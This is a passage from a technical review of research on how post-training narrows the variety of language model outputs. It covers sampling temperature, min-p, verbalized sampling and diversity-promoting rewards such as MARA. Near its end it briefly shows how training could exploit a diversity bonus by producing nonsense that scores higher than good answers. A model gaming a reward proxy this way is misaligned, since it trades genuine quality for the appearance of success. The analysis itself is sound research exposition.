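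The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety (93%) partly because training changed them so little. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they got 50–61% of answers right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, though some of them had trained for other skills, such as programming.

The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, but the researchers used 0.6 to keep the settings equal. The lower temperature makes the base model's output less varied too, so the table may understate how much variety the other models lost compared with the base model at 1.0.

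### Varied words, similar meanings

The loss was mostly in meaning. A second measure, which counts distinct word sequences, stayed level or rose on most tasks. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct sequences was 0.80, up from 0.23 for the base model, while its embedding variety was 0.20, down from 0.54. This resembles the result for rewritten personal stories in *Voice Under Revision*. (The base model's low score may partly reflect loops, which are common in base models at low temperatures.)

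A third measure, the Vendi score, uses the similarity between answers to calculate the effective number of different ones. Sixteen identical answers score 1, sixteen completely dissimilar ones score 16, and an even split between two unrelated answers scores 2. Averaged over all tasks, the score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models.

Answers with similar meanings can still disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, Think lost 78% of its embedding variety, but its answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, according to a classifier. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think was expressing several viewpoints or being incoherent.

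### Separating errors from good answers

Some of the lost variety was worth losing. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers to a sum and the trained model gives none, variety has fallen and nobody should mind. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks with automatic checks, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones only. The share of the loss that counts as real narrowing is:

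real share = (fall in variety among correct answers) / (fall in variety among all answers)

Suppose variety falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers, and from 0.20 to 0.08 among correct ones. The real share is then 0.12/0.20, or 60%, and the other 40% came from removing errors. The actual results varied widely:

| Task | Real share of the loss |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
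| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Whether the lost variety was mostly error depends on the task and on how much the check covers. IFEval checks only requirements that a program can verify, such as the format of an answer, so it counts a rambling answer in the right format as correct. Some of the 83% could therefore be the removal of bad writing.

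The result also depends on how variety is measured. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs instead of their embeddings, Think's solutions looked much more uniform than the base model's, which suggests that the HumanEval figure is too low. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found a similar problem in mathematics, where the usual measures of variety, including embedding distance, did not reliably detect whether two solutions took different approaches.

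### Better stories, but fewer kinds

The same split isn't possible for creative writing, because no program can check whether a story is correct. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. But GPT-4.1 mini, the judge Karouzos and colleagues used, chose their stories over the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and its stories were chosen over the base model's only about half the time.

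This is good evidence that the typical story improved, but much weaker evidence that nothing valuable disappeared. A trained model could win 97% of comparisons even if the 3% it lost were against the base model's best and strangest stories, and the trained model never wrote anything like them.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The Olmo study compares models with their own base model. *Artificial Hivemind* claimed that different companies' models also converge on the same answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 responses to "Write a metaphor involving time". The paper reported two main clusters of responses, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Across many open-ended prompts, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated prompts usually had a similarity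 of 0.1 to 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. They had an AI model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. The responses contained 37 different comparisons in total, including a long tail of less common ones. Among responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving.

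The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the models look, if anything, more concentrated on this prompt. Most of the tail came from responses that listed several metaphors, and five models wrote most of those lists. Of the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and 26 of the 37 comparisons did not appear in any of them. But this prompt is an extreme case, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

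Schaeffer and colleagues' second criticism matters more for the other results. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated prompts even if their ideas have nothing in common. The researchers measured the similarity of answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity was 0.70 when an AI model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did.

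Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs did, even under a sampling rule meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share that different ideas alone would produce, so some of the convergence is real. But a similarity of 0.8 is much less remarkable than a comparison with 0.1 suggests.

Another of the original results has the same weakness. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight different models on average. The original paper points out that they would all come from one model if the models were fully separate. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random from the whole pool would come from about 22 models, which puts eight closer to full separation than to complete mixing.

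Neither study compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus, so a model that uses it constantly might be reproducing human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human responses through a crowdsourcing service but left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them.

### Comparisons with people

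Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supply part of this missing comparison. They gave 23 open-weight models 390 prompts in 13 languages that human volunteers had already answered, and found these average similarities:

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

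The fairest test of whether models converge is to compare the second row with the third. That gap is less than half the gap between the first and the third. But as Davey and colleagues point out, most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. The first row may therefore be the relevant one for a population that relies on one model.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which complicates these numbers because length alone can change similarity. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured the average similarity of 20,000 online comments, using the first 10 words of each and then the first 150. With one common embedding model, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.61. They also found that an apparent convergence of technical question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT's release disappeared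 once they accounted for length.

Davey and colleagues cut the answers to 500 characters and found that the gap between one model and different people hardly changed. They didn't repeat this check for the smaller gap between different models and different people, so length could still explain some of it. The Olmo results are less likely to be affected by length, because Karouzos and colleagues used an embedding model that length barely affected in Liu and Shu's test.

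Embedding similarity also differs from human judgment. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning. The correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for whole-text embeddings and 0.61 for a method that matched the responses sentence by sentence. The researchers also used 25 measures to compare models released between 2024 and 2026. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But different models had become less alike on 14 of 21, although the embeddings of their responses had converged.

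*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) collected prompts and human stories from a Reddit writing forum and had models write stories from the same prompts. The human stories differed from each other more than any one model's stories did. Leading commercial models could imitate human narratives but didn't reproduce their variety.

### Arguments that only one person makes

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the arguments themselves rather than embeddings. They took 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in *The New York Times* and had five leading models answer the same questions. An AI model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. Its yes-or-no judgements of overlap agreed with those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

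Within a debate, 65.3% of human arguments were unique, meaning no other person in the comparison made them, compared with 3.4% of model arguments. In longer essays from *Boston Review*, 78.6% of human arguments and 18.4% of model arguments were unique. When the main argument was the same, the models also gave more similar reasons than people did, and those reasons were often vaguer. On data breaches, one human writer recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while a model wrote that security failures "create significant externalities".

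The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative argument, which may have hidden arguments that the model made only occasionally. The human writers were invited contributors, and editors may have chosen them because they disagreed. When the researchers asked the models for varied essays, 45% to 82% of a model's arguments were unique, although many of these matched no human contributor's argument.

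Kim and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with unique ones, though one of these comparisons wasn't statistically significant. If the judge in the Olmo study had a similar preference, the 97% figure would overstate how much better the trained models' stories were.

These essays came entirely from models, but people who write with AI help may keep more of their own ideas. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no sign that students' essays became more alike when they had access to AI, even though the essays contained detectable AI text. Sourati and colleagues' finding that AI polishing makes texts more alike therefore doesn't apply to every use of AI.

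### What would settle the question

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat lost diversity as a mismatch between the answers a model gives and a reference distribution of valid answers. Measuring the loss therefore requires choosing a reference first, and human behaviour isn't always the right one. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60% of the time. People favour 7 too, but the right reference gives every number an equal chance.

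For metaphors, stories and opinions, the natural reference is what people write in response to the same prompts, at a similar length and without AI help. Davey and colleagues had about three human answers per prompt, but an idea that occurs to one person in 20 would appear among three answers only 14% of the time. Researchers would need about 300 people per prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing an idea that occurs to one person in 100.

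The outputs being compared should also be equally good. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model on algebra with a version of Think that they had prevented from reasoning. Both were right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. The extra variety was useful, because taking the most common of 16 answers improved the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for Think. A similar test for fiction could compare the variety of stories from the base and trained models that readers rated equally.

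Finally, the measure has to detect rare content, and average similarity barely does. If 99 of 100 answers are identical and one is completely different, losing the different one lowers the variety score only from 0.02 to 0. Small samples make this worse. An answer a model gives 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 samples, so the Olmo figures mostly describe what happened to common answers.

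When Kim and colleagues asked for varied essays and combined the output of all five models, the essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. This measures the loss of rare ideas directly, but an argument that only one person makes may be rare because it is weak. Readers would have to rate the missing arguments to show how many were worth keeping.

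## What temperature, sampling rules and prompts recover

Retraining a model is slow and expensive, but anyone can reword a prompt, and programmers can usually change the temperature and the rule for excluding unlikely tokens. These changes can bring back rare content to which the model still assigns a small probability, but they can also let in errors, which have small probabilities too.

### One word at several temperatures

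Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 90%, twenty good alternatives share 9%, and 50,000 unacceptable tokens share the last 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 increases the good alternatives' share to about 20%, but it also increases the unacceptable tokens' share to about 22%, because a higher temperature multiplies smaller probabilities by larger factors. Temperature adjusts each token using only its probability, so it can't favour a good rare token over an equally rare bad one.

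The last column of this table gives the chance that a text with 20 such choices has at least one good alternative and no unacceptable token:

| Temperature | Most likely word | Good alternatives | Unacceptable tokens | Good alternative, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.002% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 70% |
| 1.1 | 82.9% | 13.4% | 3.7% | 45% |
| 1.3 | 58.1% | 19.7% | 22.2% | 0.7% |
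| 1.5 | 29.2% | 17.1% | 53.7% | 0.00002% |

So lowering the temperature removes the good alternatives, while raising it soon ruins the texts that contain them.

### Precision and coverage

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem using two measures. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that could really occur, and coverage (or recall) is the share of the real distribution that the model can produce. In this simple form, coverage is no use for studying temperature, because a language model can produce every text at any temperature above zero. They therefore use versions that compare probabilities, with p for the real distribution and q for the model's:

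Precision = Σ min(λ p(x), q(x))

Coverage = Σ min(p(x), q(x)/λ)

λ sets how strict the comparison is. With λ = 0.1, a text counts fully towards coverage if the model gives it at least a tenth of its real probability, and partly if the model gives it less.

Suppose the only fault of the model in the example is that it gives 1% of its probability to unacceptable tokens. For texts with 20 such choices, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 cuts its coverage at λ = 0.1 from 100% to about 5%. Nearly all good texts, including most with rare words, lose probability to texts with errors.

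Coverage can also rise at first. Verine and colleagues construct a model that is correct except at two positions in the text. At one position it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, which a higher temperature partly corrects. At the other it gives a little probability to unacceptable tokens, which a higher temperature makes worse. Coverage typically rises to a peak and then falls below its level at a temperature of 1. They also prove a general limit for texts of L tokens:

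coverage ≤ (1/λ) × (acceptable texts / all possible texts) × e^(ZL/T)

Z is the largest gap between the model's internal scores for any two tokens. As the temperature T rises, the exponential shrinks towards 1, leaving only the acceptable share of all possible texts, divided by λ. At most points in a text, few tokens fit, so that share is tiny. About 0.03% of the vocabulary covered 90% of a strong model's next-token probability in programming problems, compared with about 4% in stories.

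In their experiments, raising the temperature first increased coverage and then reduced it to zero on a toy task in which a model wrote multiplication problems. On story prompts and competitive programming, coverage rose little or not at all before falling. For programming, they measured coverage as the gap between pass@100 and pass@1. This measure is rough because a model that becomes more reliable on its first attempt can score lower without losing any solutions. They conclude that temperature works better on a model whose training already favoured coverage.

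### Matching the training data's variety

Even a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 may be less varied than its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took short openings from the training text of three families of open models and compared the real continuations with generated ones. They used embeddings to estimate the effective number of different continuations, after allowing for differences between the openings. With 20,000 samples, the estimate was 339 for the real text, 297 for plain sampling from an OLMo model, and 219 for greedy decoding.

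A simple word count showed the same order. The real continuations mentioned 95 countries, and those produced by plain sampling mentioned 83. The UK and the United States made up about 40% of all country mentions under greedy decoding, compared with less than 13% in the real text.

Wu and Farnia then raised the OLMo model's temperature to about 1.9, at which its entropy matched that of the training data. The resulting distribution still differed from the real one: about 7% of its outputs fell outside the estimated range of real continuations, and the text was less predictable than real text when scored by a separate language model. The main experiments used continuations of only two to four tokens, so errors had little chance to accumulate. Such a high temperature would probably do much more damage in longer texts.

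Their alternative, which they call a projection, leaves the temperature alone and changes the weights of outputs that the model has already produced:

1. Generate ten continuations of each opening and give them equal weights.
2. Shift weight between the ten to increase the entropy across the whole collection, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.
3. Keep the total weight of each opening fixed, so that only the mix of continuations changes.

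An exact projection provably can't move the model further from the real distribution if the target entropy is that of the real data. The proof assumes the projection can use any possible output, but the practical version can use only the ten candidates. Its effect on the main measure was small, an increase from 366 to 377 for OLMo.

In a test with 1,000 completions of a sentence about a vibrant North American city, the projection cut Toronto's share from 20.6% to 17.7% and Vancouver's from 19.8% to 13.7%, while Miami's rose from 1.8% to 4.6% and Denver's from 2.0% to 3.5%. The effective number of answers rose from 13 to 17. The projection could not add a city that was missing from the 1,000 completions.

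Neither the projection nor the higher temperature restored the original distribution. The projection kept more of its outputs within the range of real text (98% against 93%). Wu and Farnia also count it as a success that the separate model predicted the projected text more easily, with an average loss of 3.71 compared with 4.94 for the high-temperature text. But the loss on real text was 4.68, so by this measure the high-temperature text was much closer to real text, and the projected text was far too predictable.

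### Novelty and nonsense

Novelty rises and falls in a similar way. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores text on originality, the share of its short word sequences that never appear in the model's training data, and on quality, as judged by GPT-4o. It defines novelty as the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low. A text with an originality of 0.4 and a quality of 0.8 scores 0.53, while one with 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.33.

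Raising the temperature of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model from 0.5 to 2.0 increased originality throughout the range on story endings, lines of poetry and practical puzzles. But quality eventually fell faster than originality rose, so novelty, which depends on both, rose and then fell. The best temperature differed between the tasks.

Without a check on quality, randomness can look like creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) gave models a standard creativity test for people, which asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. A higher temperature raised the scores of some model families and lowered those of others. No family at any temperature beat a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary.

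### Top-p and min-p

Deleting unlikely tokens can make a higher temperature safer. In the example, at a temperature of 1, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 deletes every unacceptable token and keeps the most likely token and 12 of the 20 good alternatives.

Top-p protects much less against unacceptable tokens at a temperature of 1.3. The most likely word and all the good alternatives then have a combined probability of only 78%, so top-p must include nearly 39,000 unacceptable tokens to reach 95%.

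Min-p sampling, a newer rule, sets a minimum probability that depends on the most likely token:

1. Find the probability of the most likely token.
2. Multiply it by a fixed fraction, such as 0.01 or 0.05, to get the minimum.
3. Delete every token below the minimum.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% and draw a token.

At a temperature of 1.3, the most likely word has a probability of 58.1%, so min-p with a fraction of 0.01 sets the minimum at 0.58%. Each of the 20 good alternatives has 0.99% and survives, while every unacceptable token is far below the minimum and is removed. After rescaling, the good alternatives together have 25%, almost three times their original share. But with a fraction of 0.05, the minimum is 2.9% and min-p removes all 20 good alternatives too. The right fraction depends on how much rarer the bad tokens are than the good ones, which varies from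 word to word.

Min-p works by deleting the least likely tokens, so at a fixed temperature it can only make the choice of the next token less varied than plain sampling. It can increase variety only by making a higher temperature usable.

Researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice. The inventors of min-p reported a benefit in human ratings. *Artificial Hivemind* then used min-p as its test of sampling methods, found that 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and concluded that better solutions would have to come from training.

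Schaeffer and colleagues reject that conclusion because the failure of one sampling rule reveals little about other methods, especially if that rule never increased variety. They cite an earlier reanalysis, led by Schaeffer, of the ratings released by min-p's inventors. According to the reanalysis, the original paper left out a third of the scores and used flawed statistical tests, and the full data showed no advantage for min-p in quality, variety or the trade-off between them. The inventors ran a second human study and interpreted the results as confirming their claim, but the critics again saw no advantage. The evidence for min-p is therefore weak, though most of the criticism comes from one group.

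### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of the same name, in which the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues designed it to get around typicality bias without retraining.

The argument starts from a model that always gives the most likely response to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but when asked for five, it gives the most typical list of five, which must contain different jokes. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most typical response could be a list whose probabilities match how often each joke appears in the base model's output.

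A coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows why stating probabilities could matter. A model that always answers "heads" never produces tails. If it lists both outcomes and a program picks one at random, tails come up 50% of the time rather than 10%, so the results are more varied than the real coin's but inaccurate. If the model also gives the probabilities as 90% and 10%, and the program uses them to pick, the original odds return. Zhang and colleagues prove that a response of this kind can encode the base model's whole distribution, but they don't prove that a trained model will give the right numbers.

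They tested the method on ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini that newer ones have since replaced. Each model wrote 30 responses per prompt, five at a time when the prompt asked for several. The table gives average variety by embeddings, where 100 is the maximum:

| Prompt asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
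| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, then a list with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The standard method, in the third row, produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer did. Asking for an ordinary list achieved 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. The score averages the differences between all the answers and doesn't use the stated probabilities, so the rest of the gain came from the request changing the answers.

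People's ratings were slightly different. On a scale from 1 to 4, pairs of jokes scored 1.83 for variety when the prompt asked for one joke, 2.93 for a list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For stories, the list made almost no difference (2.76 against 2.74), but adding probabilities raised the score to 3.06. This study used only ten topics and one model for each kind of writing.

The loss in quality depended on the model. On jokes, GPT-4.1's score from an AI judge fell only from 84.3 to 83.4, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 84.3 to 76.4. Larger models also gained more variety. On a set of 300 factual questions, the method was about as accurate as asking directly.

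Zhang and colleagues also report that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. This suggests that prompting can still bring out much of that variety after post-training. But two sets of answers can be equally varied and have nothing in common, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the lost ideas came back.

A prompt that makes answers more varied can still leave many out. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it gave 100 answers in five lists of 20. California appeared five times and the answers covered 20 states, but the other 30 states never appeared. If no list repeated a state, all five lists must have contained the same 20 states.

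Across 40 questions of this kind, asking directly for an answer covered 10% of the valid answers, asking for a list covered 64%, and asking for a list with probabilities covered 67%. Continuing the conversation to ask for more answers raised coverage to 71%. The tests also gave higher scores when every valid answer appeared equally often. This suits some purposes but doesn't restore the original frequencies, since people mention California more often than Wyoming.

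### What the stated probabilities mean

A stated probability could describe how often people give an answer, how often the model itself would give it, or how likely it is to be correct. A model can be well calibrated in one of these senses and badly in another.

The probabilities in the examples in *Verbalized Sampling* don't describe the model's own behaviour. The model gives five coffee jokes probabilities of 7% to 18%, but none of them is the pun it told every time it was asked directly for a joke. In the US states example, it gives South Dakota 11%, which is almost certainly far above the state's share of mentions in ordinary text.

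Zhang and colleagues also had models play people being urged to donate to charity, and compared their donations with those of real participants. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. Direct prompting averaged 0.39. Picking from a list of replies according to their stated probabilities reduced the gap to 0.25, while picking from the list at random reduced it to 0.20. The two versions differed in who chose the length of the list, so this doesn't prove that the probabilities were harmful, but they weren't necessary for the improvement.

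Other evidence is more favourable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research by Meister and colleagues (2025) in which the opinion distributions that models stated in words matched real populations more closely than the models' token probabilities did. For questions with correct answers, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that asking for a probability distribution over several answers gave better calibration than asking for confidence in one. But *Hearsay or Fact?* notes that this worsened a small Qwen model's calibration on a set of hard mathematics problems.

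Sampling a model many times doesn't always give better probabilities than asking it to state them. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), frequencies from repeated sampling were better calibrated than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, but more overconfident for GPT-5.4-nano. If post-training has made a model give the same answer almost every time, repeated sampling will exaggerate its certainty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that Hu and Levy (2023) consider internal probabilities more faithful than stated ones, but an accurate reading of a narrowed model's probabilities doesn't restore the content it has lost.

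Someone who uses a model to simulate a population needs accurate probabilities, unlike a user who wants five different jokes, and should check the probabilities the model outputs against real data.

### Rewording the request

Simple rewording of the prompt also increases some measures of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they asked it to work out what most models would write and then do something else.

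All five rewordings spread the answers across more directions in the embedding space. The poet prompt had the largest effect on the pooled answers, raising their effective number of directions from 44 to 120. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that an AI model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The share of responses the model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses could be original metaphors or muddled ones, and the researchers didn't measure quality.

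Padmakumar and colleagues measured the originality and quality of writing by OLMo models. Asking a post-trained model for novelty made its writing slightly more original and slightly worse, and so did giving the base model unusually novel examples to imitate. Using a post-trained model instead of the base model improved both originality and quality. In poetry, 71% of the post-trained model's short word sequences were absent from the training data, compared with 41% for the base model. Texts can contain more new wording and still vary less from one another, since a model can write the same new poem for everyone.

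### Reasoning in another language

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) changes the language in which a model reasons but keeps its answer in English. Xu and Zhang began the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, and began its answer with an English phrase. They sampled four models 15 times on each of 100 open-ended questions and used a classifier to group answers that were essentially the same.

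Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different kinds of answer per 15 samples when reasoning in English, compared with an average of 5.4 across 14 other languages. Reasoning in other languages raised the share of distinct answers in all four models, by an average of 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points. Languages whose internal representations were further from English tended to help more, and mixing languages across the samples helped further.

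Quality fell by 1 to 2 points out of 100 on average, and by more in some cases. When the DeepSeek model reasoned in Hebrew, the share of distinct answers rose from 38% to 50% and quality fell from 95.8 to 89.2. Some of that extra variety may be mistakes. On questions about cultures and values, mixing languages gave broader coverage than using a high temperature or explicitly asking for variety.

### Whether the loss is beyond the reach of prompts

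These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who write in their abstract that the collapse of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. But their test was much narrower than this claim. They took the Olmo 3 models that reason before answering and inserted an empty block of reasoning, so that the models answered immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and 32% on one programming test, but variety hardly changed. On story prompts it rose by 0.046, whereas post-training had reduced it by 0.34.

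Removing the visible reasoning did not increase variety for Olmo, which is good evidence that the reasoning wasn't causing the loss. The main experiments didn't test asking for several answers, asking for stated probabilities or reasoning in other languages, so they can't rule out those methods. Xu and Zhang found that changing the language of the reasoning increased variety.

Karouzos and colleagues are probably right that the narrowing is in the model's weights, but the weights determine a different distribution for every prompt. Post-training can make one coffee joke almost certain when someone asks for a joke, and still leave many other jokes likely when someone asks for five. In that case, changing the prompt can recover jokes that repeating the original request would not produce in any practical number of tries.

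The remedy still depends on someone asking for variety. A company could build that request into its product by having the model list five café names and showing each customer one at random. If the model writes the same list every time, 1,000 customers will share five names instead of one.

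## What different rewards and training losses recover

A developer can also make a model's answers more varied by changing its training. Most proposals change the rewards, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, or the training text.

Some of these proposals aim to restore the original frequencies, so that an answer people give 5% of the time appears 5% of the time, while others make all good answers equally common. Methods that reward the model's own samples can't reward an answer the model never produces.

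### Raising the reward of rare good answers

At the optimum of reward training, an answer's probability depends on its reward and on its probability in the reference model, so extra reward can make up for a low starting probability. GX-Chen and colleagues use this in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which has three steps:

1. Choose a quality threshold, either a fixed reward or a high percentile of the rewards in each batch.
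2. Among the sampled answers that reach the threshold, find the one with the highest probability in the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Change the reward of every answer y that reaches the threshold to R(z) + β log [p(z)/p(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

As before, p is the reference model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With the new reward, the optimum for any answer above the threshold becomes:

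q*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(z)/β) × p(z)/p(y) = p(z) exp(R(z)/β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all these answers have the same target probability.

In the soup example, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.75, the anchor is "good", which has a reward of 0.8. "Briny" is ten times less likely, so its reward becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × log 10, which is about 1.03. This raises its target probability from 15% to 31%, the same as "good" and "salty". "Briny" originally had the highest reward of the four words, but MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold.

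MARA worked well on the task of picking 1 or 2, where nearly all ordinary runs had ended up giving a single answer. Many runs with MARA gave the two numbers about equally often. The results were weaker when the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a learned reward and tested it on creative questions:

| | Score from a separate reward model | Kinds of answer | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
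|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.41 | 0.220 |
| Standard reward training (RLOO) | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.54 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.193 |

The results here partly support the claim on GX-Chen and colleagues' project page that MARA "improves diversity with no loss in quality". Quality held up, and the version with forward KL gave more kinds of answer. But variety of meaning, measured by embeddings, was no better than after standard training and lower than before any reward training.

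MARA was also tested on models that write molecules as text, with rewards for molecules that bind strongly to a target and are easy to make. It found 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a leading method, though the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. The number of structurally distinct groups hardly changed in three of the four comparisons and fell from 67 to 59 in the other.

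One reason may be that MARA gives equal probability to each acceptable text rather than to each idea. If 1,000 acceptable sentences compare time to a river and ten compare it to a weaver, the river gets 99% of the target probability. Length causes a similar problem because there are vastly more possible long answers than short ones. If padding doesn't take an answer below the threshold, padded answers get nearly all of the target probability.

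### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which scales rewards by how often an outcome occurs, such as the final answer to a problem, instead of by the probability of the whole text. The model attempts a problem several times, and the method divides each attempt's reward by the share of attempts with the same outcome.

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give one correct answer, one gives a different correct answer and three are wrong. Each of the 12 gets a reward of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and the one with the different correct answer gets 16. Each correct answer therefore gets a total reward of 16, so the common one no longer gets more reinforcement just for being common.

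In the simplest case, where the model chooses from a fixed list of outcomes, the internal score zᵢ that sets outcome i's probability changes at this rate:

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − qᵢ Σₖ rₖ

Here rᵢ is the outcome's reward and qᵢ is its current probability. The score stops changing when qᵢ = rᵢ / Σₖ rₖ, so each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward. The soup example shows how this differs from the other targets:

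| Next word | Reward | Reference model | Usual optimum, β = 0.1 | MARA, β = 0.1 | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 50% | 55.8% | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| hot | 0.7 | 30% | 12.3% | 6.9% | 21.9% |
| salty | 0.8 | 15% | 16.7% | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| briny | 0.9 | 5% | 15.2% | 31.0% | 28.1% |

Neither remedy restores the original 5% for "briny". When probabilities are proportional to reward, a large number of mediocre answers can also get more total probability than an excellent one. If 1,000 mediocre answers have a reward of 0.1 each and one excellent answer has a reward of 1, the excellent one gets only about 1% of the probability.

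Sinha and colleagues tested their method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers, all of them listed. In one, the model must propose block structures that match a view from above. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the share of valid answers that the model found from 32% to 90% for block structures, from 9.5% to 61% for logical rules, and from 16% to 44% for cause-and-effect diagrams. The 44% was the best of 15 settings, though. With the same settings but 32 attempts per group instead of 16, the model found 26%.

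The method also found more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, but REINVENT's results differed so much between the two papers that these results can't show whether MARA or inverse probability scaling is better.

Both methods work only if the rare answer appears among the attempts. With 16 attempts per group, an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 appears in only about one group in 63. Inverse probability scaling also doesn't help with stories if every text counts as a separate outcome, because all 16 stories in a group then have the same frequency. To use it on stories, someone has to decide which ones count as the same.

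### Diversity bonuses and how models can exploit them

A more direct approach adds a bonus for variety to the reward. The bonus might be an answer's average embedding distance from the others in its group, or it might reward outcomes that the model has rarely produced. The bonus is another proxy that training can exploit.

Suppose a good answer has a quality of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2 from the other answers, while a string of nonsense has a quality of 0 and a distance of 0.9. If the reward is the sum of quality and distance, the good answer scores 1.0 and the nonsense scores 0.9. If distance counts double, the good answer scores 1.2 and the nonsense scores 1.8. Multiplying quality by distance gives the nonsense a score of 0, but an odd answer with a quality of 0.4 and a distance of 0.9 still scores 0.36, compared with 0.16 for the good answer.

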